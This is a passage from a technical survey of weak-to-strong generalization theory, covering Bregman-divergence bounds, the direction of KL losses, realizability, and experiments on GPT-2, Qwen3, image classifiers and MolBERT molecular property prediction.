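The misfit is the same in both rows. It measures how much the two models disagree, but not which of them is closer to the truth. If r and ε are equal, the two models make different errors of the same size, and the gain is zero even though the misfit is 2ε. This happened with the teacher w = 2x1 + x2 + x1x2 and a head on x1 alone, where the misfit was 2 and the gain was 0.

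In the swapped runs, the experimenters knowingly gave the student the worse representation. The last run in the table produced the same reversal without a swap. Charikar and colleagues returned to the eight-layer student and two-layer teacher but cut the pretraining data from 20,000 examples to 1,250, with 250 for each of five tasks. The later stages still had 2,000 examples per task. The student ended up worse than its teacher, and the plot resembled those of the swapped runs. The researchers attribute this to the simpler network learning a better representation from so little data, but their evidence is the reversal itself. Because they reduced both the number of tasks and the number of examples, the run does not show which reduction mattered more.

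A researcher who assumed the larger network was the stronger one would have read this misfit as a gain, when it was a loss of nearly the same size. A mistake this large takes few true labels to catch, because the number needed to tell a gain from a loss falls with the square of its size.

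## Does the guarantee hold for classification?

Theorem 1 does not cover cross-entropy, the loss developers usually use instead of squared differences to train classifiers. If the true probability of the positive label is p and the classifier predicts a probability of q, the cross-entropy is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), where log is the natural logarithm.

Squared loss is unusual because it is symmetric. The student's distance from the teacher equals the teacher's distance from the student, so the proof could ignore the order of the two models. With cross-entropy, the order matters. It also matters whether one averages probabilities or log-odds, since a class of models can be convex in one but not the other. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (ICML 2025) showed that the geometric argument holds for a family of losses, provided that the order and the kind of convexity match.

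### Bregman divergences

The family consists of the Bregman divergences. Take a strictly convex function ψ and draw its tangent at y. The divergence D(x, y) is the height of ψ above that tangent at x:

D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y)(x − y)

It is never negative, and it is zero only if x = y. Two choices of ψ matter here:

- With ψ(x) = x², the formula reduces to the squared distance (x − y)².
- With ψ(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), it becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

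For functions, D is the average over the inputs. Writing out the definition for target, student and teacher gives

D(t, w) = D(t, s) + D(s, w) + E[(t − s)(ψ′(s) − ψ′(w))]

For squared distance, this is the identity from the proof of Theorem 1, and the rest of that proof carries over. The last term is again the slope of the loss from s towards t, so it cannot be negative if s minimizes D(v, w) over a convex class V that contains t. Dropping it leaves the generalized Pythagorean inequality:

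D(t, s) ≤ D(t, w) − D(s, w)

Theorem 4.1 of Mulgund and Pabbaraju has three conditions:

1. The target belongs to V.
2. V is convex.
3. If D(x₁, y), D(x₂, y), … tends to zero for a fixed y, then x₁, x₂, … tends to y. This property is called sequential consistency.

For any positive tolerance, a student whose loss is close enough to the minimum then satisfies the inequality to within that tolerance. The third condition is needed only for these near-minimizers, and both squared distance and KL divergence meet it. As in Theorem 1, the result holds for any teacher.

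### The direction of the loss

Cross-entropy equals KL(p, q) plus the entropy of p, which does not depend on the prediction q. The entropy of the target therefore cancels when we compare two models, and the theorem yields

cross-entropy(t, s) ≤ cross-entropy(t, w) − KL(s, w)

The errors on both sides of the inequality are the usual ones, with the true probabilities first. But the student has to minimize KL(s, w), with its own output first. Standard training on weak labels minimizes cross-entropy, which is equivalent to minimizing KL(w, s). Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) independently proved the same inequality for the reversed loss, KL(s, w), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*.

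Standard and reversed training give different results when the student must give every input the same probability. Suppose there are two equally common inputs. The teacher gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, and the target gives both 0.8. Standard training averages the teacher's probabilities, which gives 0.7. Reversed training averages the teacher's log-odds. The teacher's odds are 9 and 1, their geometric mean is 3, and odds of 3 correspond to a probability of 0.75.

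| Training loss | Student's probability | Misfit | Student error KL(t, s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, KL(w, s) | 0.70 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.093 |
| Reversed, KL(s, w) | 0.75 | 0.112 | 0.007 | 0.112 |

The gain equals the misfit with the reversed loss but is smaller than the misfit with the standard loss. Reversed training lets a researcher infer a guaranteed gain from the misfit, but it does not always produce the better student. If the target were 0.7, the standard student would be perfect and the reversed student slightly off.

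The target in this theorem is a probability strictly between 0 and 1. If every input has one certain answer, the target is always 0 or 1, and a linear score passed through a sigmoid never reaches either value. Such a task can at best satisfy realizability in the limit, as S-shaped curves approach a jump when they become steeper.

### Convex in logits, not in probabilities

The usual classification head computes a logit, a linear score equal to the logarithm of the odds, and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function. The set of these heads is convex in logits but, like the set of S-shaped curves in the discussion of Theorem 1, not in probabilities. If a single feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2, one head might give probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and another 0.5, 0.9 and 0.988. Their average is 0.5, 0.7 and 0.744, with odds of 1, 2.3 and 2.9. No single head can produce these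 averages, because a head multiplies the odds by the same factor at each step.

The theorem of Yao and colleagues requires the set of probability functions that the strong model can learn to be convex. Last-layer fine-tuning doesn't meet this requirement in classification, because passing linear scores through a sigmoid (or a softmax, for several classes) produces a set that isn't convex. Yao and colleagues say their theorem covers this case because linear functions form a convex set, but that is true only of the scores.

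Mulgund and Pabbaraju fix this by changing the student to one that trains k heads on the same representation and predicts a weighted average of their probabilities, with the averaging weights also trained. If k could be arbitrarily large, these averages would form a convex class and the theorem would apply. For a fixed k and a task with c classes, they prove the inequality with an extra error term of order √(c/k). They also need the heads' probabilities to stay away from zero, which a penalty on large weights in the heads can enforce.

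The proof uses random sampling. Let s̄ be the weighted average of heads, however many, that best fits the teacher. If we treat its weights as probabilities, draw k heads at random, and average them equally, the result equals s̄ in expectation and has a variance of at most 1/(4k) for each class. If every head gives every class a probability of at least b, the curvature of the loss is at most 1/b in each class, so the random average has an expected misfit at most c/(8bk) above that of s̄. At least one such average does no worse than the expectation, so the best average of k heads has a misfit within c/(8bk) of the minimum.

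By the Pythagorean inequality, the student is then also within c/(8bk) of s̄ in KL divergence. Its error on the target depends on the logarithms of its probabilities, and a divergence of η can shift those by as much as √(2η)/b. This step introduces the square root and gives an error term of

½ b^(−3/2) √(c/k)

Since the probabilities of c classes sum to one, b cannot exceed 1/c, so the constant in front of √(c/k) also grows with the number of classes. With 2 classes and 100 heads, the term is at least 0.2. With 10 classes and 100 heads, it is at least 5, while a uniform guess among 10 classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3. The theorem shows that the error vanishes as k grows, but the bound is too loose to be useful at any value of k that anyone has tried. Mulgund and Pabbaraju remark that their experimental results look much tighter than the bound.

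The remedy has other drawbacks. Gradient descent reliably fits one logistic head with standard cross-entropy because the problem is convex. The reversed loss is not convex in the weights, so training may stop far from the best fit that the theorem assumes. Averaging heads enlarges the strong class, so it can also help the student copy its teacher.

### What standard training guarantees

We can instead keep the standard loss and ask which inequality it satisfies. The answer depends on the kind of convexity.

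Suppose first that the class is convex in probabilities and contains the target. The student minimizes KL(w, s), so a small step towards t cannot reduce that loss, which means

E[Σ wᵢtᵢ/sᵢ] ≤ 1

where the sum runs over the classes. The student's error minus the teacher's is E[Σ tᵢ log(wᵢ/sᵢ)]. An average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, so this difference is at most log E[Σ tᵢwᵢ/sᵢ], which is at most zero. The student is therefore never worse than its teacher in the usual cross-entropy. Its gain may still be smaller than its misfit, as in the table above.

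Ordinary linear heads are convex in logits, and for them the guarantee changes. KL divergence is also a Bregman divergence between logits, but with the arguments swapped. With φ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), and ℓ(p) for the logit of p,

KL(p, q) = D_φ(ℓ(q), ℓ(p))

The standard loss KL(w, s) is therefore D_φ(ℓ(s), ℓ(w)), which has the student in the first position, where the theorem needs it. If the target is in the class and a best fit exists, applying the Pythagorean inequality to the logits gives

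D_φ(ℓ(t), ℓ(s)) ≤ D_φ(ℓ(t), ℓ(w)) − D_φ(ℓ(s), ℓ(w))

and translating back to probabilities gives

KL(s, t) ≤ KL(w, t) − KL(w, s)

For unrestricted linear heads this is an equality, for the same reason as with squared loss. The last term is the misfit that standard training minimizes. But both errors now have the target as the second argument, so they penalize a model for putting probability where the target puts almost none, rather than for putting too little where the target puts a lot, as the usual error does. When the true answers are certain, KL(s, t) and KL(w, t) are both infinite for any head with a sigmoid, so the inequality gives no useful bound.

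One of the two errors can even rise while the other falls. Suppose a student's logit is a multiple of a single feature, which equals 1 on input A and 3 on input B, so its odds on B are the cube of its odds on A. The two inputs are equally common, and the target is in the class.

| Input | Target | Teacher | Student after standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.250 |
| B | 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.036 |

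The teacher's probability is correct on A and too high on B. To get closer to the teacher on B, the student also has to raise its probability on A, which makes it too high there. The error KL(·, target) falls from 0.137 for the teacher to 0.088 for the student, and this drop of 0.049 equals the misfit. But the usual error, KL(target, ·), rises from 0.041 to 0.051. So even for a realizable task, with unlimited weak labels and an exact fit, standard training of a linear head can make the student worse than the teacher by the measure that developers normally report.

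Published work comes close to the inequality for standard training without stating it in this form. Mulgund and Pabbaraju give the rule for swapping the arguments and note that linear heads are convex in logits, but they apply their theorem only to the reversed loss. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) extend their own result to the standard direction under an additional assumption. Their class is convex in the outputs, and they normalize each model's outputs over all inputs into a single distribution. When they compared KL(w, t) − KL(s, t) with KL(w, s) in synthetic runs, the points lay around the line of equality. Xu and colleagues prove the inequality with a residual term and point out that Mulgund and Pabbaraju had not established this direction. Convexity in logits makes both the additional assumption and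 the residual unnecessary.

### Synthetic tasks and images

Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested their recipe on synthetic tasks with 2, 10, 50 and 100 classes. They followed the pretrained run of Charikar and colleagues but replaced the linear heads with logistic ones. The student averaged 100 heads and minimized the reversed loss. The gain was close to the misfit for every number of classes, although the points scattered more at 100 classes. As in the earlier run, nothing ensured that the targets were exactly realizable.

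The image experiments used real data, with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the teacher. The students were two newer networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/8, whose representations came from a pretraining method called DINO. The researchers froze those representations and trained a classifier that averages 100 heads on AlexNet's labels, with ten runs per student. On both CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000, the student with the larger misfit had lower test loss and higher accuracy. However, each dataset has only two students to compare, and they differ in much more than their misfit.

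On ImageNet, ViT-B/8 also reached higher accuracy than Burns and colleagues had reported for the same teacher and student. Burns and colleagues had trained a single head with standard cross-entropy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju changed both the direction of the loss and the number of heads, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from each change.

To test the effect of the number of heads, k, they repeated the experiments with k = 1, 10, 50 and 100, using the largest student for each dataset. On CIFAR-10 and four language datasets, the misfit exceeded the gain by a smaller margin as k grew, with most of the reduction at small k. ImageNet did not show this pattern, and they suspect that its 1,000 classes dominate the error term, since c/k is still 10 at k = 100. On the other datasets, the misfit still exceeded the gain at 100 heads, which they attribute largely to targets outside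 the strong class.

Accuracy rose with misfit in the image experiments, but Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that their theory does not guarantee this. A student that gives every input the same probability can satisfy all the conditions and still be less accurate than its teacher. Suppose the target probability is 0.6 on two equally common inputs, and the teacher gives 0.6 on one and 0.1 on the other. Reversed training gives the student a probability of about 0.29 on both. The error KL(t, ·) falls from 0.375 to 0.207, as the theorem guarantees. But the teacher predicts the more likely label on one input and the student does so on neither, so expected accuracy drops from 50 to 40 percent.

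### The reversed loss in language models

In *Revisiting*, Yao and colleagues compared the accuracy of the two directions of the KL loss. They trained GPT-2 models to predict which of two responses people preferred, using 4,000 weak labels and one pass through the data. The reversed loss beat the standard one in all 12 combinations of dataset, teacher and student. They argue that it did better because it concentrates on the teacher's confident predictions and ignores the unreliable small probabilities. This explanation fits tasks with many labels better than a choice between two responses, where there are no minor classes to ignore.

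They also tried reversed cross-entropy, which matched or beat the standard loss in 10 of the 12 combinations. In standard training, KL and cross-entropy have the same minimum because they differ only by the teacher's entropy, which is fixed. In reversed training they differ by the student's entropy, which changes during training, so their minima can differ. On a single input, reversed cross-entropy pushes the student to put all its probability on the label the teacher favours, even if the teacher favours it only slightly. Yao and colleagues give a bound for this loss too, but it does not guarantee an improvement because it contains an additive term of log 2 ≈ 0.69 for two classes, which is the cross-entropy of a coin flip.

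Xu and colleagues confirmed that reversed cross-entropy is insensitive to the teacher's confidence. They moved the teacher's probabilities towards one half until each was only a thousandth of its original distance away. The student trained with reversed cross-entropy kept its accuracy, while accuracy under the standard loss dropped quickly as the labels became less certain. With unmodified labels, reversed cross-entropy was more accurate for all six teacher–student pairs on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, but standard cross-entropy was more accurate for five of six pairs on CAI-Harmless, a similar dataset about harmlessness. No difference was larger than 1.5 percentage points. Neither loss is clearly better in practice, and the theorem's case for reversed KL rests on a guarantee, not on average performance.

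### Results without convexity or realizability

The bias-variance analysis of Xu and colleagues, which needed neither assumption for squared loss, does without them for KL divergence too. It gives one inequality for each direction:

KL(t, s) ≤ KL(t, w) − KL(s, w) + R₁

KL(s, t) ≤ KL(w, t) − KL(w, s) + R₂

where the averages again run over teachers and students as well as inputs. R₁ is zero if the student's logits equal the average logits of the teachers that could have led to it, and R₂ is zero if its probabilities equal their average probabilities. The analysis has thus exchanged an assumption about the functions that the student can reach for one about where training leaves it. A researcher with a single teacher cannot check the new assumption directly, because the average runs over teachers that nobody trained.

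Xu and colleagues prove that the condition holds in one example with squared loss. The teacher is linear in d inputs, and its weights vary at random around a fixed vector with variance B. The student is a very wide random-feature network trained with a ridge penalty on γd weak labels, where γ < 1. As d, the number of labels and the network's width grow, the misfit approaches B(1 − γ) and the residual goes to zero. With half as many labels as inputs, the error therefore falls by B/2.

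However, the example leaves the student little to learn. The inputs have variance 1/d and the length of m stays bounded, so the part of the teacher's output that comes from m shrinks to zero, while the random part keeps an average square of B. The student improves by not copying this random variation, but that can't correct a lasting bias in the teacher. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues found in experiments on product reviews that students trained on the averaged predictions of several teachers had a lower test loss than students of a single teacher, mostly because of lower variance.

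Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, assume even less. An f-divergence between distributions P and Q is the average under Q of f(P/Q), where f is convex and f(1) = 0. The family includes KL divergence in both directions and the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. Their theorem requires only that the models give every class a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and it concludes that

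|student error − weak error| ≤ constant × √misfit

The bound is two-sided, so it allows the student to be worse than the teacher as well as better. It also holds for any function close to the teacher, even one that wasn't trained on the weak labels. It means that a student that closely copies its teacher must perform about as well as the teacher.

The constant can also be very large. For KL divergence, *Revisiting* has a version that caps the student's gain, with a constant of √2 divided by the smallest probability that the models output. That probability was 0.001 in its experiments, so the constant was about 1,400. A misfit of 0.01 would then allow a gain of up to 141, but a teacher whose probabilities never fall below 0.001 cannot have a weak error above 6.9.

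## Is realizability plausible for fine-tuned language models?

Exact realizability is unlikely when training fits only a linear head on a frozen language model, because human scores and labels rarely equal a weighted sum of a fixed set of features. The guarantee can still hold if the approximation error ε is small relative to the misfit. For squared loss and a convex class, improvement is certain once the misfit exceeds 4ε. Full fine-tuning probably lowers ε, but it undermines the other conditions of Theorem 1.

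### How to measure the approximation error

In principle, a researcher can measure ε by training the strong model on many true labels. Suppose each essay's label is its true score plus a rater's random error with variance σ². With enough labels, the strong model will be close to v*, the member of V closest to the target, and its average squared loss on fresh labels will be close to ε + σ². If two raters score the same essays independently, half the average squared difference between their scores equals σ². Subtracting σ² from the loss leaves approximately ε.

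For example, if the squared difference between raters averages 0.5, then σ² = 0.25, and a test loss of 0.40 leaves at most about 0.15 for ε. Part of that 0.15 comes from the limited number of labels. Suppose a linear head on 768 features, the width of the language model BERT-base, is fitted to 7,680 essays. By the standard calculation for Gaussian features, finite data raise the loss by about 11 percent. The loss with unlimited labels would then be 0.36 and ε about 0.11, so only a misfit above 0.44 would guarantee an improvement.

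The method is meant for cases where this test is impossible. Burns and colleagues note that nobody will have true labels for superhuman tasks that people cannot evaluate. Their own experiments use true labels to train the teachers, compare methods during development and measure the results. A researcher with enough true labels to estimate ε could train on them instead of using the weak teacher. Labels for easier cases help only partly, because ε depends on the distribution of inputs and may be larger on the cases that no available expert can grade.

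### GPT-2 models on four classification tasks

Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested their classification theorem on GPT-2 models. The smallest was the teacher, and Medium, Large and XL were the students. The tasks came from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), SciQ (science questions), CosmosQA (commonsense reading comprehension) and Amazon Polarity (positive and negative product reviews).

All representations stayed frozen. The teacher's head was trained on half of the training data with true labels, and the teacher then labelled the other half. Each student fitted an average of 100 heads to these labels, using the reversed KL loss and a penalty on large weights.

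Every student had a lower test loss than the teacher. On all four datasets, the misfit rose and the test loss fell as the student grew from Medium to XL. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute this gap largely to targets outside the strong class, and they report that strong models trained on true labels still had a "non-trivial test loss".

That remaining loss is weak evidence by itself, because cross-entropy includes the entropy of the target. If the label for every question is "yes" with probability 0.9, even a perfect model has a loss of about 0.33. The entropy cancels out of the gain, so the excess of misfit over gain is better evidence that a condition of the theorem fails. But it doesn't show whether the target lies outside the class, 100 heads are too few, or training stopped short of the best fit.

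To separate these explanations, Mulgund and Pabbaraju made the target realizable. They measured the teacher's and student's errors against the predictions of the best strong model trained on true labels, instead of against the true answers. This new target belongs to the strong class by construction. Across the language and image datasets, the gain came closer to the misfit. The students had not changed, so too few heads or poor optimization probably explains only a small part of the original discrepancy.

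The substitution doesn't measure ε or show that the students are close to the truth. The theorem applies to every target in the class, so it would still hold with a very inaccurate strong model as the substitute. The substitution can also make a loss look like a gain. In the earlier example, the target is 2x1 + x2, the teacher is perfect, and the student has a head on x1 alone, so the true gain is −1. Measured against the best strong model, 2x1, the teacher's error is 1 and the student's is 0, so the gain is +1, which equals the misfit.

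The penalty on large weights may also add approximation error. If matching the target requires large weights, the penalized student cannot match it even when the representation can express it. Repeating the experiment with weaker penalties would show how much of the discrepancy comes from GPT-2's features. The GPT-2 models are also small and date from 2019, so current models may well have a smaller ε on the same tasks.

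### Essay scores and French reviews

Charikar and colleagues ran two regression experiments on text, one of them a real version of the essay task. English learners in grades 8 to 12 wrote the essays, and each essay has separate scores from 1 to 5 for cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions. Each of the six scores was a separate target. The strong model was BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, and the teachers were smaller pretrained versions of BERT with 2 to 8 layers.

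The other experiment used French reviews of public services from Google Maps and Trustpilot, with scores from 0 to 4. The student was CamemBERT-large, a French model with 335 million parameters, and its eight teachers were smaller models from the CamemBERT and FlauBERT families. As in the synthetic experiments, training fitted only linear heads.

In both experiments the gain largely followed the misfit. Charikar and colleagues present these results only as plots, without the loss of a strong model trained on true labels, so we can't estimate ε from them. As in the synthetic runs, gain and misfit can agree even when ε is large, for example if teacher and student miss the same part of the target. This could easily happen here because the two have similar designs, and perhaps neither can detect whether an essay is coherent.

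### How the fine-tuning method changes the class

Full fine-tuning trains all the model's weights. Since it could leave every weight outside the head unchanged, its class includes every function that a linear head can reach, and its ε can't be larger than the linear head's. Burns and colleagues found a ten-point difference in accuracy between linear heads and full fine-tuning, which suggests that ε is often smaller with full fine-tuning. They conclude that the final activations do not represent the best solution to most of these tasks completely linearly. Mulgund and Pabbaraju also got lower accuracies from their heads than Burns and colleagues had from full fine-tuning, but they name the difficulty of minimizing the reversed loss as a second possible cause.

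The larger class is generally not convex, because a single network of the same size may not be able to compute the average of two fine-tuned networks' outputs. The larger class also makes it easier for the student to copy the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites large-scale experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) that trained language models on other models' outputs. In these experiments, adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's gain, even when the student had much more capacity than the teacher.

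Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. It changes a weight matrix only by adding a matrix of rank at most r, where r is small. This class is smaller than that of full fine-tuning, but the restriction on rank is not convex either. With r = 1, for example, one allowed update changes only the first diagonal entry of a matrix and another changes only the second. Their average changes both entries, so it has rank 2 and is not allowed.

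Full fine-tuning becomes approximately convex if the weights move only a little. Let θ₀ stand for the pretrained weights together with an initial head, Δ for the change in the weights and g(x) for the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at θ₀. Then

f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x)·Δ

Since g(x) does not depend on Δ, it acts as a fixed representation with one feature for each weight. Wu and Sahai use this approximation to treat linear heads and full fine-tuning in the same theory, where the features are activations for linear heads and gradients for full fine-tuning. The gradient with respect to the head's weights is h(x), so this class contains every linear head. With squared loss, it is therefore more likely to contain the target than the class of linear heads, and it is closer to convex than the class for full fine-tuning in general.

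But a model with 110 million weights has 110 million of these features, usually far more than the number of weakly labelled examples. It can typically fit every weak label, and its function class may come very close to containing the teacher. Any gain then has to come from limited data or from how training proceeds, as in Wu and Sahai's theory.

It isn't clear how well the approximation describes real fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues found that fine-tuning on weak labels changed the activations so much that linear heads trained afterwards on true labels closed 60 percent of the gap to full fine-tuning. This doesn't rule out the near-linear regime, which requires the gradients to stay nearly fixed. The gradients can barely change even when small changes to many weights add up to a noticeable difference in the activations.

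| What training changes | Convex class? | Approximation error | Ability to copy the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head, squared loss | Yes | Often substantial | Limited by the fixed features |
| Low-rank update to the weights | No | At least that of full fine-tuning | Grows with the rank |
| All weights | No | Never larger than with a linear head | High |
| All weights, near-linear regime | Approximately | About that of a linear head, or smaller | High when weights outnumber examples |

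### Reasons to expect a small error

Charikar and colleagues suggest that a strong model may come close to the target because it has seen abundant pretraining data. The variety of the data matters as well as the amount. Suppose that after pretraining, the representation supports a linear head with squared error at most η for each of several tasks t₁, t₂ and so on. If a new target is a weighted sum of these tasks with weights c₁, c₂, …, the same weighted sum of their heads approximates it. By the triangle inequality,

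ε ≤ (|c₁| + |c₂| + …)² η

If the pretraining tasks are x1 and x2, the target x2 has ε ≤ η. If they are x1 and x1 + 0.1x2, the same target is ten times the second task minus ten times the first, and the bound on ε rises to 400η. Doing well on many similar pretraining tasks may therefore be only weak evidence that a model can represent a new one.

Predicting the next word involves very many tasks. A typical language model computes a logit for each word in its vocabulary as a weighted sum of its final activations, so the difference between two logits is a linear head. For instance, a researcher can classify a film review by appending "Overall, the film was" and subtracting the logit for "bad" from the logit for "good". If the model predicts these words well, this linear head classifies reviews well.

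Prompting a model to choose between fixed answer words also uses a linear head of this kind, so the accuracy of prompting is evidence about how well such heads can do. Burns and colleagues compared prompting with full fine-tuning on seven tasks. Most models did poorly with prompts, but for the largest, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. A large model's activations can therefore support a good linear head if the prompt makes the task clear. The lower accuracy of the trained heads may partly reflect how the inputs were presented.

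Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic, since questions much like their test questions probably occur in the pretraining data. Future models may never see superhuman answers directly, so the relevant knowledge could be harder to elicit. The team reports one experiment that counts against this worry, in which models pretrained on images without class labels were trained on labels from the image classifier AlexNet and did much better than AlexNet. But people already recognize the categories in that experiment easily. Small approximation errors are most plausible for tasks that people often write about, and these are usually the tasks for which true labels are easiest to get.

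### What the activations of newer models contain

*Trust Functions* offers evidence from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from 2025. The researchers froze the model and trained small nonlinear networks on its final-layer activations to predict whether its answers were correct. Among other measures, they report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Here the outcome is 1 if the model's chess move matches the dataset's solution and 0 otherwise. Always predicting a probability of one half would give a score of 0.25.

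| True labels used to train the network | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.190 |
| 1,000 | 0.155 |
| 10,000 | 0.138 |
| 50,000 | 0.080 |

The position and the move determine the outcome, so there is no random noise to subtract. ε is therefore at most about 0.08 for this kind of head and this target, allowing for the test set of only 1,000 examples. With 10,000 labels, a researcher would have put the upper limit at 0.138, and the score may still have been falling at 50,000. Even for a single small model and a yes-or-no target, a reliable estimate of ε can require tens of thousands of true labels.

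Much of this information lies in a few directions. A network given only 16 combinations of the 1,024 activations ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 87 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for a network given all the activations. This is encouraging for simple heads, but the comparison didn't include a linear head. The networks also evaluated answers that the model had already given. In a separate test, using activations from the end of the question instead of the end of the answer lowered the rate of correct rankings from 96 to 74 percent. The networks were also less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess, so a head that works for one task may not work for a related one.

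### The strong ceiling and the recovered gap

Experimenters usually compare the student with the strong ceiling, the performance of the same strong model trained on true labels. Burns and colleagues define the performance gap recovered as

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is typically an accuracy. The value is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

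The highest recent values of the recovered gap come from methods that do more than fit all the weak labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment in which Claude agents raised the recovered gap from 0.23 to 0.97 over 800 cumulative hours of research, with Qwen3-4B-Base as the student and Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that each of the nine agents had access to an evaluation server. Computing the recovered gap requires true labels, so a search guided by it does not show that agents could find the same method without those labels.

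*Trust Functions* (ICML 2026) uses its correctness predictions to select which weak labels the student trains on. The filter itself needs true labels. For general knowledge and mathematics they came from a different benchmark than the student's training questions, and for chess from other puzzles in the same collection. The students were Qwen3 and OLMo2 models. The paper reports recovery from the untrained student's accuracy instead of the teacher's:

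recovery = (student − untrained student) / (ceiling − untrained student)

The table gives some of the reported accuracies in percent. The last column applies the definition of Burns and colleagues to the same figures.

| Task and student | Teacher | Untrained student | Filtered weak labels | True labels | Recovery | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 96 | 99 |
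| Knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 101 | 100 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.6 | 27.4 | 91 | 97 |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 41.5 | 54.5 | 76 | 50 |
| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 44.1 | 39.9 | 110 | 113 |

The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured result. On the knowledge questions, OLMo2-13B scored 74.7 percent after training on randomly selected weak labels. The recovered gap, measured from the teacher, is 83 percent, but the recovery, measured from the untrained student, is only 12 percent, because the untrained student was already 81 percent of the way from the teacher to the ceiling. The weak labels may therefore contribute little to a large recovered gap.

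Reaching the ceiling is also not the same as reaching the target. In the mathematics experiment, the filtered student nearly matched the model trained on true labels, but both got more than 70 percent of the competition problems wrong. The formulas for a linear head with unlimited data make the distinction exact. Let a = d(s, v*) be the error that the student inherits within its class, and r the teacher's error outside the class. The weak error is a + r, the student error is a + ε and the ceiling's error is ε. In terms of errors,

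gap recovered = (r − ε) / (a + r − ε)

If the teacher is worse than the ceiling, this equals 1 exactly when a is zero, regardless of the size of ε. If the target is 2x1 + x2, the teacher is 2x1 + x1x2, and the head uses only x1, then the weak error is 2 and the student and the ceiling both have an error of 1. The student recovers the whole gap but learns nothing about x2. Full recovery means that the student has learned the target only if the task is realizable, so that ε is zero.

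The ceiling measured in an experiment depends on the training procedure and the choice of examples as well as ε, so it may be lower than the best the strong class can do. In the chess experiment, Qwen3-14B was more accurate when trained on filtered labels than on the same number of true labels. Training a series of models, each on filtered labels from the one before, raised its accuracy further, to 48.2 percent. Qwen3-4B reached 38.7 percent with 25,000 true labels but only 36.3 percent with 50,000.

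The labels that define the ceiling can also be wrong. When the chess dataset counted a selected teacher move as a mistake, the chess engine Stockfish often rated that move above the dataset's solution. Replacing the teacher's moves with the dataset's changed fewer than 5 percent of the training labels and slightly lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy, from 44.1 to 43.6 percent. A student that finds the better move in such a position is marked wrong, so even perfect play would have a nonzero measured error.

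## Is realizability plausible for molecular models?

Exact realizability is no more likely for molecules than for text when training fits only a linear head. In the molecular experiments of Charikar and colleagues, the inequality in Theorem 1 fails for every teacher on every dataset, so at least one of the theorem's conditions does not hold. But the small size of the datasets could fully explain the failure, so we can infer little about the size of ε from these experiments.

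The input in these tasks is a molecule written as text, usually in SMILES notation, which lists the atoms and bonds in order. Ethanol, for example, is CCO. The model uses this string to predict one property that chemists have measured in the laboratory. Drug developers would like to know such properties before they make a compound, because a drug has to dissolve in water and also pass through fatty membranes.

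| Dataset | Molecules | Property |
|---|---|---|
| ESOL | 1,128 | Solubility in water, as the logarithm of moles per litre |
| FreeSolv | 642 | Hydration free energy, the energy change when a molecule moves from gas into water |
| Lipop | 4,200 | Lipophilicity, the logarithm of how a compound divides between octanol (an oily alcohol) and water |

*In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) specifies that the lipophilicity values are measurements at pH 7.4, not outputs of a formula.

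### The MolBERT experiment

The strong model was MolBERT, a version of BERT for molecules. Fabian, Edlich and colleagues pretrained it for 100 epochs on about 1.6 million compounds (*Molecular representation learning with language models and domain-relevant auxiliary tasks*, 2020). It learned to fill in masked parts of SMILES strings and to predict 200 descriptors, properties that the chemistry program RDKit calculates from a molecule's structure. The network has 12 layers and represents each molecule with 768 features.

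Charikar and colleagues pretrained the weak models, which had 8 to 96 features, in the same way, but with 2 layers and for only 2 epochs. They then froze all representations and fitted a linear head on each weak teacher to measured values, and one on MolBERT, the student, to the teacher's predictions. The table compares the student's actual error with weak error minus misfit, which is an upper bound on that error under Theorem 1. All figures are averages over three data splits.

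| Teacher's features | Lipop: bound | Lipop: student | ESOL: bound | ESOL: student | FreeSolv: bound | FreeSolv: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.90 | 1.07 | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.09 | 4.78 |
| 64 | 1.06 | 1.14 | −0.25 | 1.52 | 2.91 | 3.84 |
| 48 | 0.97 | 1.13 | −0.36 | 1.46 | 3.00 | 4.52 |
| 32 | 1.06 | 1.13 | −0.30 | 1.66 | −0.16 | 5.00 |
| 24 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 0.49 | 1.63 | 6.50 | 6.59 |
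| 16 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 1.88 | 4.86 | 7.36 |
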